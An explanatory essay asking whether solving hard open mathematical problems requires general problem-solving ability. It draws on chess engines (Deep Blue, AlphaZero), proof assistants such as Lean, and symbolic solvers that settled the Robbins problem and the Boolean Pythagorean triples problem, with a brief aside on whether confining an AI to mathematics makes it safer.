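# Whether solving hard open mathematical problems requires general problem-solving ability

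## The question and its terms

Mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about whether a system needs general problem-solving ability to solve hard open problems. An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet settled by proof or counterexample. General problem-solving ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems in many unrelated domains without anyone rebuilding the solver for each. One view is that solving a hard open problem requires open-ended search, new abstractions and long-range planning, and that a system capable of these in mathematics could do the same in any domain. The other view is that narrow competence can be enough, as it was in chess. The dispute was largely speculative until computers began to settle open problems. The hardest recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent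 Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a machine-checked proof of it in November 2026.

### Open problems, proofs and the programs that check them

Homework problems have answers that the teacher already knows, whereas research mathematicians try to prove that statements about mathematical objects are true or false, as the reporter Joe Howlett explains in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026). Competition problems are more like homework. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for high-school students, as challenging puzzles with known answers. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem or can be sure beforehand how difficult it is, and some problems have stayed open only because few people looked at them.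 The open-problems edition of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a standard test for AI systems, therefore uses questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, which is a workable meaning of "hard".

A proof is a chain of steps that leads from accepted assumptions to the statement being proved, and a counterexample is a single case that makes a general statement false. Mathematicians usually break a long proof into smaller theorems, or lemmas. In Howlett's toy example, a proof that seven is bigger than three might first show that seven is bigger than five, and then that five is bigger than three. Mathematics is unusual in that people can agree on whether such a chain holds. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, attribute this to shared foundations, which let anyone insist that an author spell out an argument until each step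 is a plain application of an axiom or a rule of inference. Their example is the mathematician Edward Nelson's 2011 claim that the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, contradict one another. Critics pointed to a subtle flaw, and Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim.

A proof assistant is a program that does this checking. The recent cases mostly involve Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write proofs for a computer to check step by step. Klowden and Tao estimate that translating an ordinary proof into such a language, which mathematicians call formalisation, takes about five to ten times as long as writing the proof. A small section of Lean's code, the kernel, does the checking. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages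 because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

Lean checks proofs but does not by itself find them, as Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, stresses in Asterisk. It also confirms only that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file. People have to verify that this claim is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out.

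A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and to reason. Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A general-purpose model is a language model trained on many kinds of task, including mathematics. A narrow system is competent at only one kind of task because of its design or training; chess engines and the older automated theorem provers are examples. Most AI work on mathematics also uses a scaffold, the program around a model that splits up the work, stores notes, runs several copies of the model and checks results. The evaluator is whatever scores or accepts candidate answers, whether inside or outside the system.

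Marblestone places mathematics between closed games such as Go and open-ended domains such as writing. Mathematical language can express far more than any game can, but a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct. The proof checker Lean can therefore evaluate proofs during training as well as at the end. This automatic checking may explain much of AI's success in mathematics, and few other domains have anything like it.

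### The claim and the reply

In its report on the 2025 Olympiad, Scientific American described the abilities behind written proofs as "precisely the skills required to create artificial general intelligence", meaning human-level understanding and reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, argued on the company's podcast in April 2026, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, that a proof can take hours, days or years of consistent reasoning, and a single mistake destroys it. In his view, anything that produces such proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors. Because that ability is not specific to mathematics, he expects it to carry over to fields such as biology and materials science, much as students learn mathematics in order to think logically. He adds that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics either.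 But this describes how one company builds its models, and it could be true even if mathematics needed no general ability.

The reply usually starts with chess. Klowden and Tao recall that people considered strong chess play a good measure of intelligence, but that the "chess test" fell out of use after engines outplayed the masters by mechanically exploring possible continuations. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, argues more abstractly that standard definitions of superintelligence "conflate learning with competence". A system can perform a task very well and still be unable to learn a new one.

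The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, gave his view in December 2025. He doubts that current tools can reach anything like genuine general intelligence, but thinks "artificial general cleverness" is becoming a reality. He defines this as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These may be random, rely on brute force or draw on tricks in the training data, with strict verification to filter out failures. He thinks cleverness and intelligence, which tend to go together in humans, are much less closely linked in AI tools.

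Tao concedes more here than a defender of the chess analogy has to, because cleverness across broad classes of problems is already a kind of generality. He mainly withholds the word "intelligence". His assessment of the tools is also out of date. He and Klowden wrote in March 2026 that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a completely autonomous AI, but Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) records significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July. This doesn't refute his distinction, which concerns how a system gets its results, because better results alone can't settle that.

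The answer matters for AI safety because people often assume that an AI confined to mathematics is harmless. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, count theorem proving among "human-independent" tasks and argue that, if a system goes wrong, an abstract objective such as puzzle solving seems better than one tied to human preferences. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "STEM AI", a plan to train a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics so that it does not model people. If hard mathematics requires general ability, a system good enough to be useful could also reason about much else, and confining it to theorems would give less protection than it seems to.

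### Three readings of "requires"

The sentence "hard mathematics requires general ability" has at least three readings, and the same evidence can strongly support one but provide little support for another.

On the strict reading, no system without general ability could solve a hard open problem. One narrow system that solves such a problem refutes this, but only for problems of that kind. For example, a program that settles a question by checking a huge finite list of cases is little evidence about questions that nobody knows how to reduce to a list. Success by a general system does not establish the strict reading, because the system may not have needed its general ability. Better evidence would be narrow systems repeatedly failing where general ones succeeded, with comparable effort put into both. Mathematicians may also have recast a problem before a narrow system worked on it, in which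 case the solution did depend on their general ability.

On the practical reading, the claim is that the systems that solve hard open problems also have general ability, whether or not they need it. One exception weakens this claim only slightly, because the claim rests on the overall count of cases. That count can mislead, since companies with a great deal of money and computing power have put much of it into general-purpose models, and the successes of those models partly reflect where the effort went.

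On the transfer reading, ability acquired or shown in mathematics carries over to other domains. A general-purpose model that does well in both mathematics and biology is weak evidence of transfer, because its developers trained it on both. Better evidence would come from testing one model in another domain before and after extra mathematical training. Marblestone reports that the company Harmonic raised $75 million on the prospect that training on mathematics would improve models' reasoning elsewhere, and he calls the extent of such transfer an open question. The transfer reading may be true even if the strict one is false, because training on mathematics could greatly improve reasoning even if mathematical problems can be solved by shortcuts.

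### Why resources have to come in

Without limits on time and memory, the strict reading is simply false. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and a checker such as Lean's kernel can decide mechanically whether a given string is a valid proof of a given statement. So write a program that lists every string of one symbol, then every string of two symbols, and so on, and passes each to the checker. If the statement has a proof, that proof has some finite length, and the program reaches it in the end. The program has no concepts and no plan, and it can do nothing else. (If the statement has no proof, it runs for ever.)

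The cost is another matter. Take an alphabet of 100 symbols and a proof of 1,000 symbols, about the length of a longish paragraph. The number of candidates of that length is

100^1,000 = (10^2)^1,000 = 10^2,000,

and all the shorter strings together add only about one per cent. Suppose a computer checks 10^18 strings a second. In ten billion years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds, it gets through 3 × 10^35 of them. Give each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe a computer of its own, and the total rises to 3 × 10^115, which is still only about one part in 10^1,884 of the list. Howlett retells a mathematician's thought experiment, borrowed from Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", about a library that contains every possible proof. The mathematician's point was that his colleagues would be ecstatic to work there. The listing program has such a library, but without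 a catalogue.

"Requires" is meaningful here only if resources are limited. The claim worth debating is that no system can solve hard open problems with feasible time and computing power unless it has general ability. That depends on what is needed to narrow the search for a proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has 200 steps, with 30 legal moves at each. That gives 30^200, or about 10^295, possible sequences. A guide that leaves two plausible moves per step cuts them to 2^200, or about 10^60, which is still far too many to search. A guide that leaves an average of only 1.1 moves per step cuts them to about 190 million, which an ordinary computer can check. Such a guide might consist of knowledge about one area of mathematics, or it might work equally well elsewhere.

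In July 2026 Alpöge used Fable, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. In *Brute intelligence*, Benn Stancil quotes Tao's judgement that the example was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". Something therefore narrowed the search, but it is unclear whether that was a skill specific to polynomials or a much broader ability.

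### Signs of the three ingredients

The claim depends on three ingredients, and each needs an outward sign if anyone is to look for it in a particular case.

Open-ended search is search in which nobody has listed all the possible steps in advance, so the searcher must invent some of them. Interviewed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt contrasts contest problems, which involve a very constrained set of techniques, with research, where "you try everything". Steps here are mathematical moves rather than symbols, because every formal proof is a string of symbols from a known list, and if symbols counted, even the listing program's steps would all be known in advance. A sign of open-ended search is a construction, an auxiliary statement or a reformulation that the designers had not listed.

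Abstraction-building means forming a new concept or definition that makes a problem, and usually others, easier. One sign of it is a definition that is missing from earlier literature and without which the proof fails or becomes much longer. A stronger sign is that other mathematicians use the concept on other problems, but this can take years, so it helps little in judging very recent proofs. Mohammed Abouzaid is one of eleven mathematicians behind First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on lemmas from its organisers' own unpublished work. He likened the machine proofs to 19th-century mathematics. Howlett explains the comparison by saying that mathematicians often prove things by inventing a concept, whereas the AI systems seemed only to combine existing tools in new ways. Howlett also mentions a machine proof that several reviewers found beautiful and would never have thought of.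 This is evidence that the proof took an unexpected route, which need not involve a new concept.

Long-horizon planning means choosing intermediate goals and keeping to them over a long chain of dependent steps. Its signs are lemmas that the system states early and uses much later, and plans that it revises when a lemma fails. Length alone is not a sign, since checking a million separate cases is long but needs no plan. Bubeck measures progress by "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can simulate, which he says has grown from minutes to days or even a week within two years. Because this is a measure of length, it does not by itself show planning. A scaffold that stores notes and assigns subtasks may also be doing part of the planning.

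### Four questions for every case

A solved problem bears on the three readings only once it is clear who or what did which part of the work. Four questions bring that out:

1. What narrowed the search: a list of moves fixed by the designers, a learned guide, human hints, or sheer computing power?
2. Who supplied the concepts, including the form in which the system received the problem?
3. Who kept the plan, and for how long: the model, its scaffold or a person?
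4. What else can the system do, without anyone rebuilding it?

The first three questions are often hard for outsiders to answer. In First Proof's first round, publicly available chatbots solved two of the ten problems when the organisers simply posed them. Google's in-house effort solved six, and five of OpenAI's solutions seem to have held up, but outsiders could not see the full process or how much the companies had consulted human mathematicians. Lauren Williams, another of the organisers, told Howlett that once humans take part at all, it becomes really hard to say how much the humans and the AI are each doing.

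The questions can be only partly answered for Ernest Ryu's work on Nesterov's method, a technique in optimisation theory. Ryu, a researcher at OpenAI and former mathematics professor, had spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old open problem about the method without solving it. With ChatGPT he solved it in twelve hours over three evenings. By his account, he checked the model's work for errors and steered the conversation in promising directions. So the model's proposals and his steering narrowed the search together, and he seems to have kept track of the plan, at least from one evening to the next. It is harder to say who had the decisive idea, because he was steering throughout. ChatGPT can do many other things, so the episode counts as one case for the practical reading. It gives the strict reading almost no support, because nothing in it shows that Ryu would have failed with a narrower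 tool.

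## Chess

People claimed that playing chess well required general intelligence decades before a machine could test the claim. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. A year earlier, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the strict reading to chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds and formal systems. He speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk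 about poetry.

Hofstadter's prediction failed in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in a match in February 1996, after which the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans, as he admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). The program had none of the generality that Hofstadter expected. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, wrote that the 1996 version could only produce the next move, and couldn't say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

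Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before the second match. In a New York Times report from February 1996, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he says that he used to think chess required thought and now realises it doesn't. A machine can bypass deep thinking, he says, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He still held this view after 1997. In a profile by James Somers, excerpted by The Dish (2013), he says, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" According to the blog Chance and Necessity (2014), he regards the machine as a very sophisticated calculator that offers no insight into intelligence.

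Hofstadter gave up the claim that chess requires thought but kept his idea of what thought is. By 1996 he was making the claim about music and literature instead. People who believe that hard mathematics requires general ability could likewise decide, each time a narrow system proves a theorem, that this theorem didn't require it, and then no evidence could count against their claim. Hofstadter did have a reason to change his view of chess, though, because he could see how the machine worked.

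### How Deep Blue chose a move

From the current position, Deep Blue listed every legal move, every reply to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on for six or more steps, building a tree of possible continuations. An evaluation function then scored the positions at the ends of the branches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how programs of this kind score positions. People choose features of a position, such as the pieces left on each side, their freedom to move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature gets a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. Because the score is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, the program searches further until the position is quiet.

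The program then carries the scores back up the tree. On its own turns it takes the highest score available, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the lowest. Suppose it can play A or B. The opponent has two replies to A, with scores of +3 and +5, so A is worth +3. The program then finds that the opponent's first reply to B leads to −1. B is worth at most −1, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program can drop B without looking at them. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the final choice of move.

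Pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a chess program must examine. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a tree twelve moves deep (six by each side) has 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, end positions. At 200 million positions a second, examining them all would take about 535 years. If the program always tries the best move first, pruning leaves about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, which takes 18 seconds. Real programs fall between these extremes, and much of the work in chess programming is finding ways to guess the best order in which to try moves.

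Simon thought Deep Blue's selectivity in searching for moves was enough to call it a thinker. He conceded that he had not foreseen how large a role brute force would play, but he thought human players also combine brute force with selectivity, in a different ratio. The philosopher John Searle answered that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players have complete information and every position has an optimal move, so a better chess machine matters no more than a better pocket calculator. Searle is right about the game, but the existence of an optimal move doesn't settle whether finding it in limited time requires thinking, just as the existence of a formal proof doesn't settle whether finding the proof does.

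Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, reported that Deep Blue showed "elements of strategic understanding" as it searched deeper. Deep Blue did not keep a plan from one move to the next as a person does, but it searched far enough ahead that its moves looked planned. This makes long-horizon planning hard to identify from a system's moves alone. Deep Blue's engineers had supplied its chess concepts, and it searched using fast hardware and pruning.

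### How AlphaZero chose a move

AlphaZero, a program that Google's AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017, is built around a neural network. Given a position, the network returns a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is an estimate between −1 and +1 of how the game will end. In chess the policy covers a fixed list of 4,672 moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways to move a piece), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. AlphaZero used no handmade features, opening book or alpha-beta search.

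AlphaZero's network guides a tree search, which in training runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a path from the current position, favouring moves that the search has seldom tried, that the policy rates as likely and that have led to high values so far. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, which is averaged into the values of the moves along the path. The number of visits to each move then gives a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's first guess because the search has looked ahead.

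AlphaZero learns by self-play. The network starts with random settings and plays both sides. At the end of a game the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's value, p its policy, π the probabilities from the search, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Suppose the network rated a move at 0.1, the search gave it half of its visits, and the player went on to win from a position that the network had valued at 0.2. The squared error in the value is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training nudges the value towards 1 and the move's probability towards 0.5. The next search starts from a slightly better guide, and so it produces slightly better targets.

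After nine hours and 44 million games of self-play, Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion and a much stronger program built on Deep Blue's approach. Critics objected to the playing conditions, including the fixed minute per move, and to a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero (Chess Programming Wiki). DeepMind (2018) reported a longer match with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move, which addresses the complaint about time. The hardware complaint is harder to settle because DeepMind says that its chips and ordinary processors are not directly comparable. The speeds below come from Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, for 1997, from Silver and colleagues for 2017, and from VentureBeat for 2018.

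| Match | Winner's result | Winner's positions per second | Loser's positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 | 2 wins, 3 draws, 1 loss | 200 million | 2 |
| AlphaZero v. Stockfish, 2017 | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 80,000 | 70 million |
| AlphaZero v. Stockfish, 2018 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 60,000 | 60 million |

(The Dish gives a peak of 330 million positions a second for Deep Blue.) AlphaZero's learned guide thus made up for a speed deficit of nearly a thousand to one. Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search". That is only partly right, because AlphaZero still looked at 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million in a minute. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told VentureBeat that a grandmaster looks at perhaps 100 per decision.

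AlphaZero also independently discovered the twelve chess openings that humans play most, so it did not need general ability to find what people had taken centuries to work out. The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, learned Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, points out. Each trained player was therefore narrow, though AlphaZero could be called somewhat general if the training method counts as the system. Even that method required its designers to supply the exact rules of each game and a network shaped to a grid.

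### Why a narrow method was enough

The two machines have little in common except the game, but chess made the task easier for both because every position has a short, complete list of legal moves. A search can go through all of them, and a network can give each one a probability. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, remarked that chess programs rely on the limited effective branching of the move tree.

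Every game also ends with a definite result. Even two beginners moving at random will reach a win, loss or draw under the rules. Silver and colleagues scored overlong games as draws, so all 44 million practice games gave AlphaZero's network a result to learn from. Deep Blue needed these results much less because its judgement came from people.

Self-play then gave AlphaZero unlimited practice against an opponent of its own strength that improved at the same rate. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every time and so learns almost nothing from the results. The training games also had the same rules and the same goal as match games.

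Hofstadter wrongly assumed that any strong chess player must play the way people do. People need judgement and abstraction because they can examine so few positions. Davis thought that the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping outside the game to work out where Deep Blue was weak. He added that abstraction would still be valuable after a future defeat. Abstraction is still valuable, but Kasparov's later defeat shows that a player can do without it.

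### How far the analogy reaches proof

Proof search resembles chess more than it may seem to. Both have strict rules, which a checker such as Lean enforces for proofs, and neither has hidden information. Their search trees also have a similar shape, because a chess player needs only one good move at each turn but an answer to every reply. Similarly, a prover needs only one good step for each goal, but that step can split the goal into several smaller ones, all of which need proofs. Tree search can therefore be used for both.

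Unlike chess, mathematics has no finite list of legal moves to search. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding 1. The result has a prime factor that is not on the list, so no finite list is complete. The decisive step is choosing that number, when logic would have allowed any other. A prover can also introduce any lemma. Formal checking rejects illegal steps but still leaves infinitely many legal ones. Language models have helped more, because training on existing mathematics lets them suggest a handful of plausible steps, including expressions that no designer listed. A search can then treat these suggestions as its legal moves, but they may leave out the only step that works, whereas the list of legal moves in chess always includes the best one.

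A prover also gets no result until the proof is complete. Suppose it picks a workable step nine times out of ten, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. It finishes a ten-step proof about one time in three (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35) but a 200-step proof only about once in 1.4 billion attempts (0.9^200 ≈ 7 × 10^−10). Real provers can back up and try again, which improves these odds, but an attempt at a long proof may still yield nothing to learn from. Formal checking helps by certifying each lemma along the way, but it doesn't show whether a true lemma brings the theorem any closer. AlphaZero's value function gives that kind of guidance in the middle of a game. Developers can train a similar function for proofs, but it learns from finished proofs, so it is least reliable on problems that nobody has solved. Trying to disprove the statement as well gives the prover a second way to get a result, but if both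 attempts fail, it has learned little, whereas AlphaZero learns even from a draw.

Theorem proving also has no opponent that improves along with the prover, and the difficulty of an open problem is fixed. Machine-made practice problems can partly replace the opponent. A program can generate special cases and weaker versions of a hard statement until some are easy enough to solve, and train on those. AlphaProof, the DeepMind prover closest in method to AlphaZero, learned from a huge number of machine-made problems. But self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, while someone has to design a generator that makes problems both solvable and relevant. There may also be no problems of intermediate difficulty, because the special cases of a conjecture may all be easy and the whole difficulty may lie in getting from them to the general statement.

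Proving theorems is easier than playing chess in one respect. AlphaZero had to choose a good move every minute, game after game, and could not take any back. A theorem prover can fail a million times as long as it succeeds once and the checker rejects the failures. Unreliable guessing is therefore far more useful in mathematics than in chess.

Formal checking and practice problems do little to help a prover find useful new definitions. AlphaZero's network formed its own internal features of a position, but it could use them only to choose among moves that the rules already allowed. A mathematician can define a new kind of object, whereas a chess player cannot add a piece to the board. Lean accepts any well-formed definition, whether or not it is useful. If a prover did not need new definitions, its situation would be much closer to AlphaZero's, and closer still if mathematicians had already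 reduced its problem to a finite list of cases.

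## Two open problems settled by symbolic solvers

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024), a sceptical paper by the philosophers Dean and Naibo, opens with the prediction about the theorem. In October 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, and seven months later Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Both predictions came true nearly thirty years late, if the Robbins result counts as important. Twenty years after EQP's proof, a different program settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring whole numbers. EQP and the later program are both symbolic solvers, which manipulate formulas by fixed logical rules, and neither uses a neural network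 or trains on examples.

### The Robbins problem

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations. Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Huntington's student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation, with one "not" fewer, could replace it:

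n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Ordinary logic obeys the Robbins equation, because "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true exactly when x is true. The hard question was whether every collection of objects, finite or infinite, with operations + and n that obey Robbins's three equations must also obey every law of Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington found neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many students and colleagues, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*. Every finite collection of this kind is Boolean, which isn't difficult to prove, so a counterexample would have been infinite and a computer could not have found one by listing small cases.

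Steve Winker made the main human advance in the early 1980s. According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), he proved by hand, with some insight from computer searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains elements C and D satisfying n(C + D) = n(C). The remaining task was to show that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair.

### How EQP derived and discarded equations

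William McCune wrote EQP at Argonne National Laboratory. He gave it the Robbins equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x), which denies Winker's condition. EQP then derived consequences until one contradicted that assumption.

Its basic step, paramodulation, replaces equals by equals inside another equation. Take a second copy of the Robbins equation, with the letters u and v:

n(n(u + v) + n(u + n(v))) = u.

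This copy contains the piece n(v), and the whole left side of the first copy is also n of something. So let v be that something, n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)). The first copy says that n(v) is then x, and the second copy becomes

n(n(u + n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) + n(u + x)) = u.

This is a new law that holds in every Robbins algebra. The program calculates the value of v instead of guessing it. It uses a matching procedure called unification, which finds the most general substitution that makes two pieces of formula identical. Two given equations overlap in only finitely many essentially different ways, and unification finds them all, so EQP had something like a list of legal moves, which mathematics in general lacks. The list kept growing, because each new equation could combine with all the earlier ones.

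Much of EQP's design kept that growth down. When the program derived an equation with one side longer than the other, it could use the equation to shorten other formulas, as long as no variable appeared more often on the short side. If it had derived n(n(x)) = x, for example, it could have deleted every double "not". It dropped equations above a size limit that McCune set. It also avoided rewriting inside any part of a formula that an earlier substitution had introduced, because it could have done so before the substitution.

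EQP treated x + y and y + x as the same expression, which avoided many pointless steps but made matching require much more computation. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which the expressions x + x + x and y + z + u + v match in 1,044,569 ways. McCune kept only the simplest matches, of which there are 139 in this example, though this rule could have discarded every route to a proof.

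### What McCune did and what EQP did

McCune wrote that finding the proof was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button" (quoted in Marciszewski 1997, *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*). He ran EQP, looked at the output, adjusted the settings and ran it again. The settings included the size limit, the rule about simplest matches, and how strongly EQP favoured short equations over old ones when choosing what to combine next. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he needed fourteen searches, each lasting several days, and about five weeks of processor time in all.

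The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. Dean and Naibo report that it attempted 2,612,977 rewrites and generated 49,548 equations. The proof they describe has only 13 lines. It shows that C = x + x and D = n(n(x + x + x) + x) satisfy C + D = C, another condition that Winker had proved sufficient. In ordinary logic this D is "false", so the proof in effect constructs a zero from three equations that contain no zero. Because EQP could not print a detailed proof, McCune used its output to guide a second program, Otter, and a small separate checker verified Otter's proof.

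Dean and Naibo stress that EQP proved a reformulation of the problem that a human, Winker, had shown to be sufficient. That is true of the 1996 proof, but it overstates how much the result depended on Winker. McCune reports in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* that a later search derived Huntington's equation directly from Robbins's, so Winker's lemma gave the program an easier target but wasn't needed to reach the original one. McCune's tuning of the settings is harder to discount as a human contribution. He didn't know the solution, so he couldn't steer the search towards it, but he could see when a search was filling up with useless equations.

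EQP had no plan, formed no concepts, and did little besides prove equational theorems. *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune, 1997) describes a prover for equational logic and tests it on 33 theorems, mostly about structures that resemble groups and lattices. The New York Times reported in 1996 that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it. "Creative" describes the 13-line proof better than the search that found it, which used nothing about Boolean algebra except the equations McCune typed in. Mathematicians learned little from EQP's proofs about why the theorem is true, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, and every proof known by 2000 was based on them.

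### Colouring Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4, 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham asked, in effect, whether you can colour all the whole numbers so that no triple is all one colour. He conjectured that this is impossible with any fixed number of colours, and offered a $100 prize. The Boolean version of the problem allows two colours. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that two colours are enough for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

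They first turned the question into one about propositional logic, which has only true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". Let the variable x₃ be true if the number 3 is red and false if it is blue, and so on for the other numbers. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4, 5 they are

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅).

The first clause rules out three blues and the second rules out three reds. The formula that joins the clauses for every triple up to some limit is satisfiable (some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true) exactly when a suitable colouring exists. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether such a formula is satisfiable.

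Up to 17 there are five triples: 3, 4, 5; 6, 8, 10; 5, 12, 13; 9, 12, 15; and 8, 15, 17. They involve 11 different numbers, so a full table would have 2¹¹ = 2,048 rows. A solver needs far fewer steps, because most choices force others:

- Make 3 and 4 red. The second clause above then leaves only "not x₅", so 5 must be blue.
- Make 12 blue. Since 5 is blue too, 13 must be red.
- Make 9 blue. With 12 blue, 15 must be red.
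- Make 8 red. With 15 red, 17 must be blue.
- Make 6 red. With 8 red, 10 must be blue.

Six choices have forced the other five colours, and no triple has a single colour, so the formula is satisfiable.

Proving that no colouring exists takes more work, because it means ruling out every possibility. The smallest Pythagorean example is far too large to do by hand, but replacing a² + b² = c² with a + b = c gives a similar problem that is short enough to work through here. Suppose the numbers 1 to 5 can be coloured red and blue so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. If 1 is red, then 2 is blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 must be blue. Now 1 + 4 = 5 forces 5 to be blue, while 2 + 3 = 5 forces it to be red, a contradiction. If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colours exchanged,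 so no colouring exists.

That argument splits the problem into two cases and refutes each. Heule, Kullmann and Marek's method, Cube and Conquer, does the same on a huge scale. It first picks variables whose values force many others and fixes them in different combinations. Each combination, called a "cube", defines a subproblem. A fast solver then works on each subproblem by following the forced consequences, guessing when nothing is forced, and backtracking when it meets a contradiction. The subproblems are independent, so many processors can work on them at once. Together the combinations cover every colouring, so if no subproblem has a solution, neither does the whole problem.

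The formula for 7,825 has 3,745 variables after simplification, so a full truth table would have about 10^1,127 rows. The computation took a little over four years of processor time, or about two days on 800 cores. It produced a certificate of about 200 terabytes that a separate program can check step by step. For 7,824, a single good colouring is enough to prove the result.

Nobody can read the certificate, but checking it is routine, so there is little doubt about the theorem. Heule and Kullmann, who helped prove it, later suggested that it may be an "alien truth", a fact that people can state in a line but that has only gigantic proofs. The computation also doesn't directly settle the case of three colours, but a conceptual argument might have covered every number of colours at once.

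### What the two cases have in common

EQP and Cube and Conquer refute the strict reading for at least some open problems, because each solved a problem that people had tried and failed to solve, and neither has anything like general problem-solving ability. A defender could answer that a SAT solver is general because it works on any problem that somebody can write as a propositional formula, from circuit design to timetabling. But the solver has this range only because people translate each problem for it, and it can't start on an unfamiliar one without them. Dean and Naibo call both methods general-purpose, but they mean that the programs don't depend on what the formulas are about.

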